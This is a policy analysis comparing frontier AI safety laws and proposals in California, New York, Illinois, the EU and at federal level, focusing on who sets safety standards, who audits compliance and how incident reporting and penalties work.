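The public should learn a little more once two annual reports become mandatory on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must publish one on what whistleblowers have reported, and the Office of Emergency Services must publish one on critical safety incidents. Both will contain only anonymised, combined information, so readers might learn, for example, that employees reported six breaches of frameworks, but not which companies were involved.

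### Who sets the standard and who checks

Other laws and proposals divide the work differently. In the table, "the standard" means the rule that a company has to meet.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | Who sets the standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The company, on ten required subjects | The Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Largely the company, in its own framework | The state, with no required audit |
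| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026, with audits from 2028 | Largely the company, in its own framework | An independent auditor, every year |
| EU AI Act | Commission can impose fines since August 2026 | The Act, with details in a Code of Practice and the company's framework | The European Commission |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with state agencies preparing them | The state, for the auditors themselves | Independent verifiers and registered auditors |
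| California's November proposals | Recommendations | The state | Independent testers, with state power to order a shutdown |
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies | Auditors that the companies choose |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The company, but verifiers judge whether the largest companies' frameworks are adequate | Auditors and licensed verifiers |

#### New York and Illinois

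New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same computing threshold as California's law. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models now exceed it, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models.

In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's bill to California's SB 53 because the New York bill required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company can't lower those standards by rewriting its framework. But the group was writing before the governor signed the bill in December. Mondaq now says the two states' laws impose much the same duties, including safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, so they may no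 longer differ in this way.

Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party. These compliance audits will begin in 2028, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. An auditor could check, for example, whether a safety trial took place and who approved the release.

An audit of this kind makes promises easier to verify, but it may also encourage companies to make vaguer ones. Under SB 53, a company might break a precise promise about its internal work without anyone noticing. An annual audit makes discovery much more likely, so the company has more reason to avoid making such a promise. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and called it one of the country's strongest on frontier AI safety. The endorsement may reflect real support for audits, but it is also fairly easy for a company to accept an audit against a framework it writes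 itself.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", whatever they have promised. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the three states, so it covers more models. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it write their own safety frameworks, including their own risk tiers, and report to the Commission's AI Office. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

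In the EU, vague terms such as "as appropriate" don't fully protect a company from enforcement. The European Commission could accept that the company followed its framework and still find that it had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. To do so, the Commission would have to judge for itself what mitigation is adequate. This is harder than checking the company's conduct against its framework, and regulators have to rely on the same unsettled science as everyone else.

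The possible fines are also much larger, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California would have to prove about 600 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to reach a similar total.

Regulators with strong powers still need good information to use them. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the scope of the Act's duty to report serious incidents is uncertain. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software service RubyGems, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that the unclear duty may partly explain this. It recommends a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

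CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments increasingly agree on the broad outline of these rules but still disagree on definitions and scope. As a result, a company may have to report an event in the EU but not in California, or the reverse.

#### California's next steps

Two California laws provide for outside assessment of AI, but as Random Lengths News describes them, neither requires developers to hire an assessor. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Those standards could address the conflicts of interest that arise when a company hires an evaluator it also does business with.

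Governor Gavin Newsom's proposals of 18 November 2026 would go much further. They come from a report he ordered in September, with advice from a group of experts. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

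State standards would largely remove the incentive to write vague frameworks, because every company would have to meet the same baseline regardless of what its framework said. They would also bring back the difficulties that led California to rely on companies' own texts. The state would have to decide how much uplift is too much and keep that decision up to date. The proposals are recommendations, and their effect will depend on the Legislature and the state's next governor.

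Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also regard SB 53 as a first step. They think its main value is producing evidence for later laws, and they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Some of the study's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports, and the study discloses each move.

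### Federal promises and federal powers

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the auditors' reports. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord carries no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also sets no detailed standard for what auditors must test.

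A company could meet these terms with either a thorough or a superficial audit. Outsiders can check a few things, such as whether a company has named an auditor and formed the committee. But the accord sets no deadline for either, so nobody can say when a company is late.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might still be able to enforce some of these commitments. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* repeats an argument that companies exposed themselves to FTC action by making their commitments public. The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework that a company calls voluntary. If Anthropic advertised a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy and didn't have it, the FTC could ask whether the claim had misled customers, regardless of the document's status under SB 53.

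This route has limits too, because the FTC would have to show that the company misled people about something that mattered to them, and few customers read safety frameworks. A company could also defend a broken commitment by showing that it had presented the commitment as a goal, which is how Anthropic presents its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Reuters reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry doesn't mean that the FTC has accused them of anything or that it regards safety frameworks as enforceable promises.

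Congress is considering a more direct approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Los Angeles Times, *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026). *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes the bill's terms. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo annual audits of whether they had followed it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire verifiers licensed by the Department of Commerce.

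These verifiers would judge whether the company's framework, if followed as written, was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This would directly address the incentive problem, since a company with an empty framework would pass the compliance audit but fail the verifier's review. The verifiers' judgments would depend heavily on who defined "acceptable".

One concern raised in the newsletter is that too few organisations would qualify as verifiers, leaving developers to wait months for a review. Representative Josh Gottheimer has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, and he wants the government itself to review the most advanced models.

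A federal law could also weaken the state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the FRONTIER Act would override some state rules. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker one, a company's framework could go back to being a statement of intent. Tam reports that none of the federal proposals had become law by late November.
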